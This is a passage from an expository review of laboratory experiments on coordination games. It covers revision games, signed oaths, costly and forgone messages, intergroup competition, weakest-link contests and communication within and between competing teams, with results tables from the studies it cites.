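4. At the deadline, the efforts that players last prepared become their actual choices, and only these count for pay.

Suppose each player gets a chance to revise every ten seconds on average. An effort level chosen with a minute left has less than a 1% chance of being final, so it is almost the same as a message that costs nothing and isn't binding. The chance rises to 37% with ten seconds left and 82% with two seconds left.

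Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014) developed the theory of how such a stage can narrow the outcomes of a coordination game. We can see why by working backwards from the deadline in a game where Ann and Bob face the 1990 payoffs and can choose only effort 1 or 7. Once both are at 7, neither will lower their effort, because $1.30 is the most they can earn. If Ann is at 7 and Bob is at 1, Bob will switch to 7 at his next chance, however late it comes.

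Suppose both are at 1 and Ann gets a chance to revise. With two seconds left, Bob has only an 18% chance of getting another turn, so Ann stays at 1. But with more than about seven seconds left, Bob will probably get another turn and follow her, so Ann does better by going up. Staying at 1 throughout is therefore no longer an equilibrium. In a group of six, the first player to go up needs more time, because five others have to follow. With about 20 seconds left, the chance that all five get another turn is one half.

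This argument depends on the random timing of revisions. If everyone revised at the same fixed moments, the last revision would be the original game, with all its equilibria. The argument also depends on the prepared efforts being binding at the deadline, because otherwise the announcements would be cheap talk.

Avoyan and Ramos found that their procedure significantly increased people's earnings and led to more efficient outcomes than several forms of non-binding communication. Players could communicate in those comparisons too, so communication alone cannot explain the gain. Random timing may also help prevent the last-second panics that Deck and Nikiforakis saw, because nobody can count on a chance to drop out just before the deadline.

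### A signed oath

A promise may also become harder to break if the sender has sworn to tell the truth. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) tested this in Paris in *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, using a two-player game in which only the receiver takes a risk. The receiver can take a certain €9.75 or rely on the sender, and then earns €10 if the sender cooperates and €3 otherwise. If the receiver relies on the sender, the sender earns €5 by cooperating and €4.75 by not cooperating. If the receiver plays safe, the sender earns €3.

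People played ten rounds, each with a different partner. In each pair, the sender could announce what they intended to do before choosing. The sender had every reason to cooperate, but the receiver stood to lose far more by cooperating than they could gain, and so needed to be over 96% confident that the sender would cooperate too.

In the oath treatment, an experimenter met each person alone before they entered the laboratory and offered them a form headed "solemn oath". Those who signed swore to tell the truth and give honest answers throughout the experiment. Signing was voluntary and did not affect pay, and 54 of the 60 people signed.

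| | Messages | Messages and oath | No messages | Oath, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient outcome | 53% | 75% | 41% | 36% |
| Receiver relied on the sender | 59% | 77% | 49% | 43% |
| Sender chose to cooperate | 80% | 93% | 81% | 84% |

The oath made no difference when people could not send messages, so it seems to have worked by making the messages more believable rather than making people more cooperative in general. Senders announced their true intentions in 94% of games with the oath and 76% without it.

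Even so, trusting the sender paid barely more than playing safe, and only with the oath. Calculated from the shares of each outcome, average earnings for receivers who relied on the sender were about €9.79 with the oath and €9.21 without it, compared with €9.75 for playing safe. The sessions without an oath also came from an earlier experiment, so the people in the two conditions may have differed in other ways.

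An oath might matter more in a larger group. In Blume and Ortmann's minimum-effort game, each player played with eight others. If an oath had raised the share of kept promises from 86% to 94%, the chance that all eight kept their word would have doubled to about 61%, enough to make choosing 7 worthwhile.

### Paying to play

People can also reveal their intentions by what they give up. Suppose a place in the 1990 minimum-effort game costs $1.00. An effort of 4 or less can earn at most $1.00, so anyone who buys a place hoping to make money must plan to choose at least 5 and expect the others to do the same. If all the buyers reason this way, they can rule out the lower equilibria without talking. Forward induction is the term for working out what someone plans to do from what they have already given up.

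In 1993 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil auctioned the right to play the median game and found results that fit forward induction. But an auction may help for other reasons. Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer argued in 1996 that players who have paid to play may simply avoid any choice sure to lose them money. An auction may also select the most optimistic people, who would have chosen high efforts anyway. Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger note in *Coordination via delay* (2023) that Vincent Crawford and Bruno Broseta later built a model to separate this selection from forward induction.

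Cooper and colleagues offered one player in a stag hunt a payment for not playing, rather than charging an entry fee. When the payment was large enough to be a serious alternative and the player turned it down, the pair usually reached the efficient outcome. A similar option helped in Battle of the Sexes, but players took the payment more often than forward induction predicts.

### What people infer from silence

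If a costly message is convincing, just having the option to send one might be enough for players to coordinate. Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016), in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, tested this with the stag hunt from the 1992 experiment, where the safe action pays 800 and the risky action pays 1,000 if both players take it. Before each round, both players could announce an action or stay silent. A message cost nothing, 10, 100 or 300 points, depending on the treatment.

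Suppose everyone expects Ann and Bob to stay silent and play safe, but Bob spends 100 points to announce the risky action. If he still planned to play safe, he would end up with 700, less than the 800 he could have had by staying silent. Ann can infer that he plans to take the risk, so she takes it too, and Bob earns 900. Silence followed by safe play is therefore unstable, because either player could gain by paying to announce the risky action.

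Sending no message and then taking the risk is stable, since both players already earn 1,000 points and a message could only cost them money. Forward induction therefore predicts that people will take the risk without sending a message. This prediction holds only if the message costs less than the 200 points the pair could gain. If it costs 300 points, a sender would earn at most 700 even if the message worked, so nobody has a reason to send it and players learn nothing from each other's silence.

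Blume and colleagues had 250 people in Pittsburgh play 40 rounds with partners drawn at random from groups of ten.

| | No messages | Free | Cost 10 | Cost 100 | Cost 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of ten | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Players announcing the risky action | – | 89% | 24% | 11% | 5% |
| Players taking the risk | 42% | 87% | 83% | 76% | 28% |
| Players taking the risk when neither sent a message | 42% | rare | 76% | 72% | 23% |

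Charging 10 points per message, worth less than half a cent, cut message use by almost three quarters, but people still took the risk about as often as they did when messages were free. When a message cost 300 points, they mostly played safe, so merely seeing a message option on the screen did not explain the risk-taking at lower prices.

In the first round, pairs that stayed silent already took the risk significantly more often when a message cost 10 or 100 points than when messages were impossible. The pattern therefore did not depend on people first using messages and later finding that they could do without them.

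The 76% and 72% in the last row are slightly below the 80% needed to break even. But people who took the risk after staying silent earned more than 800 on average, probably because many of them were in groups where nearly everyone took the risk. In five of the 14 groups where a message cost 10 or 100, people sent hardly any messages and took the risk more than 90% of the time, while in another they took it only 35% of the time. One of the three groups without messages also settled on the risky action, so the 42% is an uncertain baseline.

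When messages were free, players may instead have taken silence as a lack of commitment. If only one player sent a free message, fewer than half of players then took the risk. But nearly all of these cases involved the same three people, one of whom had trouble reading the screen.

Blume and colleagues found that standard models of learning, limited reasoning and random mistakes do not predict efficient play without messages. Neither does the assumption that everyone is rational and knows that the others are too. Predicting it requires assuming that players start from an outcome everyone expects and ask who could gain by departing from it. It would be surprising if students reasoned this way, but they may have reached the same conclusion more simply, by assuming that a partner with doubts would have sent a message.

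### Silence and waiting in larger groups

Blume and colleagues doubted that silence would reassure people in groups of more than two. Kriss and colleagues found that in groups of nine playing the minimum-effort game, people sent far fewer messages when sending them carried even a small cost. People sent more messages, and reached the efficient outcome more often, when they paid only a small share of the cost themselves. Under some conditions, the best policy for a firm was to pay most but not all of the cost.

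A player who pays for a message bears the whole cost, while everyone in the group benefits if it works. Dietrichson and Jochem (2014) modeled this trade-off with people who reason imperfectly and sometimes make mistakes. In the model, communication improves the group's prospects, but for many combinations of costs and payoffs the group still ends up at the lowest effort in the long run.

Waiting can be a signal that costs nothing. Jin and colleagues gave groups of four a game in which the risky action pays only if all four take it. Each player could commit to the safe action at once or wait. Those who waited learned whether anyone had already chosen the safe action, and then made their own choice.

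A player who intends to play safe gains nothing by waiting, and waiting could hurt the others, who may take the risk after hearing that nobody has played safe so far. If people avoid hurting others when they lose nothing by doing so, everyone should wait and then take the risk if nobody has played safe. In a separate task, over 90% of subjects showed this mild concern for others.

The option to wait significantly increased efficient outcomes, both in fixed groups and in reshuffled ones. Most people also chose the strategy the theory predicts. Waiting may help partly because a player who sees that someone has already played safe can avoid the loss.

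### Merged groups that could buy communication

People who most need to communicate may not realise that they do. Fehr (2011) tested this in *The Persistence of "Bad" Precedents and the Need for Communication* with 204 students in Berlin, using the turnaround game's payoffs with a bonus rate of 8. Groups of three first played ten rounds. After the tenth, the minimum was 0 in 35% of groups and 40 in 19%. Fehr then merged each more successful group with a less successful one to form a group of six, and told each original group the other's latest minimum.

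Some merged groups could not communicate for the next ten rounds, and some could send free messages announcing their intended effort. In the rest, each member voted on whether to have messages for a fee of 20 points per person per round, and one randomly chosen member's vote decided for the group. If messages raised everyone's effort by one step of ten hours, each person would gain 30 points, more than the fee.

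Of the 96 people who voted, 49 were in favour. Support was 69% among those whose last effort before the merger had been below 20, but only 36% to 38% among the others. People who had seen coordination fail were more willing to pay to prevent it. Members of successful groups seem to have expected their success to continue, and nothing in their votes suggests that they considered the other group's poor record.

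Their optimism looked reasonable at first. In the groups without messages, members from the less successful groups raised their effort in the first round after the merger, and those from the more successful groups mostly kept theirs up, but effort then declined.

| | No messages available | Free messages | Vote against messages | Vote for messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay per round, after any fee | 210 | 254 | 220 | 281 |

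Groups without messages gained little from their efforts, since everyone could have earned 200 by always choosing 0. Groups that voted against messages did not do significantly better than those that never had the option, so passing up the chance to communicate did not reassure people here as it had in pairs. Members learned only one person's vote and could infer little from it about the other four.

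Groups that paid for messages earned more than groups that got them free. In the first round after the merger, 72% of efforts were coordinated in the paying groups and 21% in the groups with free messages. Messages were also more truthful in the paying groups. Fehr suggests that people have more confidence in messages when the group has chosen to have them. But groups with more supporters of communication were also more likely to get it, and those supporters may have given the messages more attention. By the last five rounds, the difference in effort between the two kinds of group was no longer significant.

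In some sessions, Fehr unexpectedly offered a second vote and five more rounds. Only 28% of people in the unsuccessful groups voted for messages this time. None of those groups got them, and none recovered. Even in successful groups that had paid for messages, 58% of members gave some other reason for their success, such as trust or the task being easy.

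## Two groups competing on their minimum effort

Members of a group may not need to talk to coordinate if they are competing against another group. In 2002 Gary Bornstein, Uri Gneezy and Rosemarie Nagel had pairs of seven-person groups compete over ten rounds of the 1990 minimum-effort game. In one version, "winner takes all", members of the group with the higher minimum effort earned the usual amount and members of the other group earned nothing. If the groups tied, everyone earned half the usual amount. In a milder version, both groups earned the usual amount and the winners also got a bonus.

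Chen and Chen, in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, report the average efforts.

| | Average effort |
|---|---|
| No prize, no news of the other group | 3.6 |
| No prize, but players learned the other group's minimum | 3.5 |
| Bonus for the winners | 4.5 |
| Winner takes all | 5.3 |

Both prizes raised effort significantly. These are averages of individual choices, so the minimums must have been lower.

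### How a prize changes the game

Suppose the members of a group playing for the 1990 payoffs all choose effort 4, the members of a rival group all choose 5, and the group with the higher minimum wins a bonus of 60 cents per person. Without the bonus, a member who goes up to 5 needs a 50% chance that the other six will do the same to break even. If a tie earns both groups the full bonus, the extra effort still costs ten cents but can bring in 80 cents instead of 20, so the break-even chance falls to 12.5%. If the other six decide independently, each must go up with a probability of about 71%, compared with 89% without the bonus.

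The rule for ties matters. Riechmann (2005), in *Dynamic Behavior in Minimum Effort Coordination Games*, notes that Bornstein and colleagues split the bonus between tied groups, while a later experiment paid each the full bonus. The table shows how likely it must be that all six colleagues go up one step for a player who also goes up one step to break even, assuming the rival group stays where it is.

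| Group's position | No prize | Bonus, paid in full to tied groups | Bonus, split between tied groups | Winner takes all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step behind | 50% | 12.5% | 20% | 0% |
| Level | 50% | 50% | 20% | 7–10% |
| Ahead | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Paying tied groups in full gives a group a strong reason to catch up but no extra reason to overtake. Splitting the bonus between tied groups rewards both catching up and overtaking. Under winner-takes-all, members of a losing group earn nothing anyway, so they lose nothing by trying. This rule also removes the safe action, because effort 1 no longer guarantees 70 cents.

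A bonus doesn't remove any of the bad equilibria, however. An outcome is stable whenever all members of each group choose the same effort, even if the two groups differ, so there are 49 equilibria. If one group is at 3 and the other at 5, a member of the trailing group who goes up to 5 alone pays twenty cents more and leaves the group's minimum at 3. Both groups can also stay at 1. Winner-takes-all adds equilibria in which the losers choose different efforts. If at least two of them are below the winners' effort, none of them can raise their group's minimum to that level alone.

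In Riechmann's model, competition does not solve the coordination problem. Players usually respond to the last round's minimum effort but occasionally choose at random. When these random choices are very rare, groups spend almost all their time at effort 1 in the long run, with or without a rival group.

But competition can make high effort last longer in the model if players aim for the better group's minimum instead of their own group's. When each player chooses at random 10% of the time, a single group of seven at effort 7 has a 53% chance of staying there in the next round. With two such groups, the chance that at least one stays at 7 is 78%, because both would have to drop in the same round for high effort to be lost. If only one drops, its players can return to 7 by aiming for the other group's minimum.

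### Near-efficient groups and the cost of losing

In *Competition as a coordination device*, Riechmann and Weimann (2008) paid both groups the usual amount and gave the winners a fixed bonus, which both groups received in full if they tied. Riechmann and Weimann concluded that strategic uncertainty is the true cause of coordination failure, and that well-designed competition can remove almost all of it.

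Riechmann gives figures for the second-to-last round from the 2004 version of the study. Six groups of seven playing alone had an average minimum effort of 2.17 and an average effort of 2.60. In four pairs of competing groups, also of seven, the averages were 6.38 and 6.64. Four pairs is a small sample, but the gap is very large. It is larger than the one Bornstein and colleagues found with their bonus, although their figures average all rounds, including the early ones.

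The results do not establish that competition worked only by reducing uncertainty. A bonus also makes success more rewarding, so players may try even if they are no more confident in one another. *Within-team competition in the minimum effort coordination game* (Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote, 2004) reports that effort was higher still in another of Riechmann and Weimann's treatments, in which players could communicate before choosing. That is better evidence for Riechmann and Weimann's diagnosis, because messages do not change the payoffs.

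Whether competition makes people better off depends on what the losers earn. Under winner-takes-all with the 1990 payoffs, two groups that tie at effort 7 earn 65 cents per person. If one group wins at 7, its members earn $1.30 each and the losers earn nothing, which also averages 65 cents. However well they coordinate, players under this rule earn less on average than the 70 cents each would get if everyone chose effort 1 in the ordinary game.

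Losing groups do better in the bonus version. No group's minimum can exceed 7, so an average of 6.38 means that the lower group in each of Riechmann and Weimann's pairs must have averaged about 5.8 or more. With the 1990 payoffs, members of the competing groups would have earned about $1.21 each before any bonus, compared with 77 cents in the groups playing alone. Competition would therefore be worth its cost if the bonuses averaged less than 44 cents per person. In contests over a fixed prize, by contrast, effort that only helps a group beat its rival is wasted.

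### Firms competing for investors

Myung (2013), in *Improving Coordination and Cooperation Through Competition*, made the prize depend on other participants. In each session at two California universities, four "investors" received 100 francs each per round, which they could put into either of two "firms" or keep. Each franc invested returned between 1 franc, if the firm's minimum effort was 1, and 2.5 francs, if it was 7. Each firm had six workers, who stayed together for ten rounds and earned, in francs:

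1,100 + 400 × (lowest effort in the firm) − 200 × (own effort) + total investment in the firm

The comparison sessions had only one firm, and its workers learned how much investment it had received before they chose their effort. Their effort couldn't change that amount, so the break-even chance in that round stayed at 50%. A higher minimum could attract more money only in later rounds.

At first, investors divided their money about equally between the two firms, but by the last round they put 98% into the better one. On average, for each extra level in a firm's lead, investors moved about 17% of the money towards it in the next round.

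Workers in competing firms chose efforts 1.15 levels higher on average than workers in firms without a rival, or about 4.3 compared with 3.2. In both conditions, workers wasted about one level of effort each by exceeding their firm's minimum, so most of the extra effort raised the minimum, which was roughly 3.3 with a rival and 2.1 without. Each condition had only four sessions.

Myung also divided the competing firms into better and weaker, according to which of each pair had the higher minimum effort by round 5. The better firms chose efforts 2.15 levels above the firms without a rival, while the weaker firms did not differ significantly from them. This split exaggerates the benefit for the better firms, since the better of any two groups will tend to beat an average one. The weaker of two groups will likewise tend to fall below average, so the weaker firms did fairly well to match the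 average firm without a rival.

Workers in the weaker of two competing firms still earned less than workers in firms without a rival. In the last round, each received about 7 francs from the investors, compared with 267 in the average firm without a rival. That difference of about 260 francs is more than the 200 francs each worker gains when everyone's effort rises by one level. Averaged over both competing firms, though, workers probably came out ahead, because their higher effort was worth about 230 francs per round, while they received about 67 francs less in investment by the end.

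Withholding money did not have the same effect when investors had no rival firm to give it to. In the sessions with a single firm, investors gave only 38% of their money to firms with a minimum effort of 1 in the last round, compared with 96% to the others, but there was no sign that this raised effort.

### Cooperation after the competition

After the last round at one of the universities, Myung had the workers play a prisoner's dilemma they hadn't been told about. Each played once with an anonymous member of their own firm. If both cooperated, each earned $3, and if both defected, each earned $2. If only one defected, the defector earned $4 and the cooperator $1.

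Overall, 37.5% of workers cooperated. The odds that a worker would cooperate rose by a factor of about 1.5 with each extra level in the firm's first-round minimum. The worker's own first-round effort did not by itself predict cooperation. Myung concludes that people are more likely to cooperate if their group has coordinated well, even when defecting pays more.

This is weak evidence that competition makes people more cooperative. The best predictor of later cooperation was a firm's minimum effort in the first round. Ten rounds of competition could not have produced it, because workers chose their first efforts before seeing how either firm performed. Firms that happened to contain more trusting people may have had both a higher first minimum and more cooperation later. The last-round minimum, which could reflect the competition, was a weaker predictor and significant only at the 10% level.

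Myung also suggests that people who started with high effort and were let down by their firm became less willing to cooperate. The estimates do not support this, because they imply that the firm's first minimum made little difference for someone who started at 7.

### Incentives, information or identity

Unlike members of an isolated group, members of a competing group can win money, may know how the other group is doing, and may start to feel that they belong to a team.

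Telling players the other group's minimum does not seem to be enough to raise effort, since it made no difference in the 2002 experiment when there was no prize. It isn't necessary either, because Myung's workers never learned their rival's minimum. It may still help when there is a prize. Riechmann reports that in both experiments with prizes, the better group's minimum strongly influenced what players did next.

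Simply dividing people into groups does not seem to be enough either. In *The Effect of Selected Intergroup Competition on Group Coordination*, Dąbrowski (2017) randomly split 19 students in Warsaw into two halves, with no prize and no information about the other half. The minimum effort stayed at 1 in both halves. It rose only when the players who had chosen the highest efforts were put together, which is an effect of sorting rather than competition. But these results come from a single group of students.

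Chen and Chen ran a much larger test of group identity without a prize. They had 216 people play a two-person minimum-effort game for 50 rounds, with a partner drawn at random each round. Players chose an effort from 110 to 170 and earned the lower of the two efforts minus 0.75 times their own. A higher effort was therefore worthwhile only if the player was at least 75% confident that the partner would match it.

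In most sessions, each player drew a red or green card that assigned them to a group of six. They then played only with members of their own group or only with members of the other. In half the sessions, the groups also chatted online beforehand about which of two artists had painted a pair of pictures. People in the matching control sessions worked on the same puzzle alone.

The table shows efficiency, where 0% is the lowest total a pair could earn and 100% is the highest. A pair that always chose 110 would score 60%.

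| | Own group | Other group | No groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 66% | 62% | 63% |
| Cards and painting puzzle | 87% | 62% | 65% |

Drawing a card of the same colour had no significant effect. After the chat, people playing within their own group averaged an effort of 166 in the last five rounds, compared with about 133 in the control sessions. People who had chatted but then played with the other group did no better than the controls, so the chat did not simply teach them to coordinate.

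Identity may be only part of the explanation, because people playing within their own group had also just talked to their future partners. Those who had asked more questions about the paintings later chose higher efforts within their group. Other members had answered 94% of these questions, and Chen and Chen suggest that the people who asked were returning the help. Players also rated their attachment to their group at only about 4 out of 10 on average. Each condition had three sessions, so differences between sessions could matter too. Efficiency reached 80% in one of the control sessions.

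Chen and Chen think that identity also explains why competition worked in the 2002 experiment. In their model, people care partly about their own earnings and partly about the average earnings of the others in their group. The model predicts high effort in their two-person game if each player gives the other's earnings more than a third of the total weight. For a group of seven with the 1990 payoffs, the same formula requires more than five sevenths. People would have to care about their teammates' average earnings more than two and a half times as much as their own, which seems unlikely among strangers in a laboratory.

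The prize is a simpler explanation, because it directly lowers how confident players need to be that the rest of their group will choose high effort. It is less clear whether the rivalry has any effect beyond the money. An experimenter could test this by paying some groups for beating a rival and others the same amount for reaching a fixed minimum effort.

### Competition inside a team

Competition between groups gives teammates a shared goal. Fatas and colleagues tested competition within groups, which sets teammates against one another, with 72 students in Valencia in fixed groups of four. Players chose an effort from 0 to 50. They normally earned 50 cents, plus two cents for each unit of the group's minimum effort, minus one cent for each unit of their own. Under within-team competition, anyone who chose the lowest effort lost their share of the team's output, unless all four chose the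 same effort. In a third treatment, players got back whatever they had spent above the minimum, so high effort carried no risk.

After ten rounds, the experimenters unexpectedly announced ten more. The earnings below are averages for these later rounds, calculated from the published choices.

| | Ordinary game | Within-team competition | Excess effort refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 6 | 6 | 6 |
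| Groups in which all four ever chose 50 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Groups with a minimum of 0 in round 20 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Average minimum in round 20 | 6 | 12 | 43 |
| Average earnings per round, rounds 11–20 | 54 cents | 59 cents | 84 cents |

Competition pushed groups towards the extremes of effort. Someone who expects to be the lowest can avoid the penalty by choosing a higher effort than a teammate, but can also limit their losses by choosing 0, which always pays 50 cents. Someone who chooses an effort in between may pay for that effort and get nothing back.

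One group had raised its minimum effort to 40 by round 14. The two members who tied for the lowest effort in that round each earned only 10 cents, although they had chosen almost as much as the others. In the next round, someone chose 0. By round 18, two members were choosing 0 and a third had dropped to 3, and the group never recovered.

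## Talk within and between competing groups

Communication and competition can each raise a group's minimum effort, but whether it is a good idea to combine them depends on what the effort achieves. In the games that Riechmann, Weimann and Myung used, a group earned more money when its minimum effort was higher, even if it didn't beat its rival. Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012), in *Communication and Efficiency in Competitive Coordination Games*, studied groups whose effort only improved their chance of winning a prize. When the members of each group could talk among themselves, they coordinated better but earned less.

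### A contest for a fixed prize

Two groups of three students at Purdue University in Indiana competed with each other for 30 rounds. In each round, every student received 60 "francs" and could spend any whole number of them on effort. The lowest effort in each group determined who won:

chance that group A wins = (lowest effort in A) ÷ (lowest effort in A + lowest effort in B)

If both minimums were 0, each group had an even chance of winning. Each member of the winning group received another 60 francs, and everyone lost what they had spent. Economists call this a weakest-link contest. It works like a lottery in which each group holds only as many tickets as the member who bought the fewest.

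Each player starts with 60 francs and can expect to earn a further 60 times their group's chance of winning, minus their own effort. When all members of a group choose the same effort, nobody can raise the group's minimum alone, so that effort is stable unless a member would gain by lowering theirs. If the rival group's minimum is y, nobody gains by lowering a common effort of up to √(60y) − y, because only above that level does the last franc of effort add less than a franc to the expected prize. When both groups choose the same effort, the limit is 15 francs, so there are equilibria from 0 to 15.

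The six players together receive 180 francs in prizes per round whatever they do, so their average earnings are always 30 francs minus their average effort. The efficient equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, which is also the safe action. In the ordinary minimum-effort game, the two are at opposite ends of the effort scale.

Suppose both groups start at 8, and then group A's members begin to talk and agree on the effort that earns them most. Later, group B's members can talk too.

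| Everyone in A chooses | Everyone in B chooses | A's chance of winning | Each A member earns | Each B member earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 50% | 22 | 22 |
| 14 | 8 | 64% | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| 14 | 15 | 48% | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| 15 | 15 | 50% | 15 | 15 |

Group A gains about two francs per member by going up to 14, while group B loses about eight. Once group B can coordinate too, it goes up to 15 and group A follows. Both groups again have an even chance of winning, but every player now spends seven francs more.

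Before group members could talk, the difficulty of raising their choices together had protected both groups from escalating competition. This is clearest when everyone chooses 0. If all three members of one group raised their choices to 1, they would win for certain at a cost of one franc each, but a member who did so alone would just lose a franc. If each group can act like a single player, the only equilibrium left is the one at 15.

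### Better coordination and lower earnings

In eight pairs of groups, nobody could talk. In another eight pairs, the members of each group could chat privately among themselves for 60 seconds before each round. *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games* (Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang, 2015), a follow-up to the experiment, reports these averages.

| Francs per round | No talk | Talk within both groups |
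|---|---|---|
| Lowest effort in the group | 8.3 | 18.9 |
| Average effort | 11.2 | 20.1 |
| Effort above the group's minimum, per person | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Earnings from the contest, per person | 18.8 | 9.9 |

Talking made group members better at matching their efforts, which saved each person 1.6 francs in wasted effort. But the higher minimum effort cost each person 10.6 francs, and earnings fell by almost half. All these differences are statistically significant.

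Groups that could talk spent more than the 15 francs that theory predicts. Overspending is common in contests. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015) cites a sample of 30 experiments on contests between individuals, in which the median overspend was 72%. Some people seem to enjoy winning for its own sake. One Purdue student wrote, "we might earn 10 francs less, but we can increase chances of winning."

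The payoffs also give players little reason to stop escalating. If everyone is at 20, a player who drops to 15 gains only 0.7 francs, but costs each teammate 4.3 and gives each rival 4.3, so a loyal team member would probably stay at 20.

Cason and colleagues also let players communicate with the rival group. Competition then became less destructive and payoffs rose. In a weakest-link contest, no single player can profit by breaking an agreement to spend nothing. To profit, a whole group would have to break it together, which is hard to arrange if the rivals can read every message.

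Talk with rivals can also help when such an agreement is easier to break. Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori (2012), in *Communication in intergroup conflicts*, found that groups spent significantly more when they could talk only among themselves than when they could not talk at all. In their contest, a group's chances depended on the sum of its members' efforts, so one member could raise them alone. Sheremeta reports that talk between groups made these contests less intense too.

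### What players said to each other

Two assistants who did not know the hypotheses independently recorded which kinds of message appeared in each group's chat in each round. When both groups could talk, members reached an agreement in 82% of chats. They urged one another to compete by raising effort in 33% of chats and suggested cooperating with the rivals by lowering effort in 23%.

Cason and colleagues estimated how effort varied with these messages, adjusting for what both groups had done in the previous round. Effort was 5.7 francs higher when members called for more competition and 10.5 francs lower when they suggested holding back. It was 15.3 francs higher when members bullied others or threatened punishment, but such messages appeared in only 3% of chats.

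They suggest that frequent talk about winning helps explain why communication made competition more aggressive. But calls to hold back were only somewhat less common, and each had a larger estimated effect. Multiplying each estimate by how often the messages appeared gives about +1.9 francs for talk about winning and −2.4 francs for calls to hold back, so the two roughly cancel out and can hardly account for a nine-franc rise in average effort. More likely, effort rose because groups could now agree on a higher number and move to it together.

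These estimates may not show cause and effect, since players who already want to spend more will also say so. An experiment by Gerald Eisenkopf, which Sheremeta reviews, gives firmer evidence that the content of communication matters. Eisenkopf gave each group a leader who could recommend a level of effort, and varied what the leader stood to gain. Groups spent most when their leader profited from high effort and least when the leader profited from low effort.

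### When only one group can talk

In the follow-up, eight more pairs of groups played the same contest, but only one group in each pair could chat. The groups that couldn't chat behaved much like those in the original silent contest, with an average minimum of 8.9. The groups that could chat had an average minimum of 13.6 and wasted only 0.4 francs per person above it.

When the rival group's effort is 8.9, a group earns the most with an effort of about 14, so the groups that could talk came close to the best reply. This suggests that talking doesn't necessarily make a group overspend. The large overspending appeared when both groups could respond to each other's increases. Calls to compete were also half as common when only one group could talk, appearing in 17% of chats.

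The groups that could talk knew they had an advantage. One member wrote, "i bet we'd be dumb like them if we couldn't talk." The table shows each group's average earnings per person, by who could talk.

| | Rival group silent | Rival group talks |
|---|---|---|
| Own group silent | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| Own group talks | 22.7 | 9.9 |

When only one of the two groups could talk, the talking groups earned 3.9 francs more than groups in the contest without talk, but this gain is not statistically significant. Their silent rivals earned 6.8 francs less, a significant loss, and most of what they lost went to the talking groups. Average earnings across both groups fell by only 1.5 francs, so one-sided talk did much less damage than talk on both sides.

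### Groups that voted to talk

Cason and colleagues then let 24 groups vote on whether to open a chat. Members voted after ten silent rounds on a chat for the next ten, and they voted again before the last ten. The chat was free but required a unanimous vote.

In the first vote, 65 of the 72 students voted for a chat, and 17 groups got one. In the second, 68 voted for it, and 20 groups got one. When both groups in a pair talked, they earned an average of 8.9 francs per person, compared with 16.4 in the silent rounds at the start. Yet only one of the 17 groups that had tried talking gave it up.

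In theory, the choice resembles a prisoner's dilemma. A group never does worse by talking, whatever its rival does, but both groups would earn more if neither talked than if both did. The averages in the table only partly fit this theory. Groups seem to earn more by talking when their rival is silent, but against a talking rival, silent groups earned slightly more than talking ones. That difference is not significant, but the same pattern appeared among the groups that voted. Against talking rivals, silent groups in that sample earned 11.7 francs and talking groups earned 8.9. By the second vote, most groups had a rival that talked, so it is doubtful that they earned more by talking too.

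They may have cared more about keeping up with the other group. A silent group facing a talking one earned about half as much as its rival and won less often, while two talking groups were on equal terms. All four groups that switched from silence to talk in the second vote had earned less than their rivals in the previous ten rounds. Cason and colleagues also suggest that people simply like to communicate, or enjoy feeling part of a group.

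Some people may also have voted for the chat to avoid boredom. Groups without one had to wait 60 seconds before each round, or ten minutes in total. The near-unanimous support may therefore overstate how much people valued talk as a way to win.

### When effort produces something

In *Communication, cooperation and collusion in team tournaments* (Sutter and Strassmair, 2007), talk within competing groups had the opposite effect on earnings. Pairs of three-person teams at the University of Innsbruck competed for ten rounds, with each member choosing an effort from 0 to 100. A team's output was the sum of its members' efforts plus a random amount between −40 and 40. Each team earned 1.5 points per unit of output, shared equally among its members, and the team with the lower output paid 90 points to the other.

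An effort of e cost a player e²/100 points, so each extra unit cost more than the one before. If all six players choose the same effort, each earns 1.5e − e²/100 points on average, which peaks at about 56 points when effort is 75. Players who care only about their own earnings should choose 62.5, because they pay the full cost of their effort but share its proceeds. Players who care about their whole team should choose 100, because they also want their teammates to win the transfer.

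| Who could talk | Average effort | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 58 | 46.4 |
| Each player with one member of the rival team | 60 | 46.5 |
| Members of the same team | 89 | 50.1 |
| All six players together | 76 | 50.4 |
| Players chose between a team chat and a chat for all six | 81 | 49.4 |

Earnings were significantly higher, by 3.7 points, when teammates could talk to one another. Most of this gain probably came from efforts becoming less scattered, which lowers the total cost of a given average effort because each extra unit costs more than the last. Average effort also rose from 58 to 89, but if everyone had chosen exactly the average, this would have raised earnings by only about 0.8 points, because 89 is well above the best level of 75.

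Talking with rivals did not help when each player could message only one rival and no teammates. Players mostly used these private chats to complain about their teammates. When all six players could read every message, average effort was almost exactly the level that is best for everyone.

Players who could choose their audience used the team chat in every round but the joint chat in only 46% of rounds. In 8% of observations, someone proposed lying to the other team. Average effort was 70 when the two teams agreed on what to do and 84 when they did not. Sending more messages to the other team made no difference by itself.

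In both experiments, talk within groups raised effort and made it more even. This makes the players richer only when an extra unit of effort adds more to the two groups' combined earnings than it costs. It never does in the Purdue contest, while in Innsbruck it does up to an effort of 75. In the 1990 minimum-effort game, a group whose members raise their effort together gains all the way to 7, the highest effort allowed, so competition with a rival group cannot push effort past the profitable level.

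Sutter and Strassmair advise firms that run team tournaments to help teammates talk to each other but restrict talk between teams, because the firm wants high effort and does not bear its cost. If rival teams agree to work less, the players save money but the firm loses output.

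## Teams that decide together as one player

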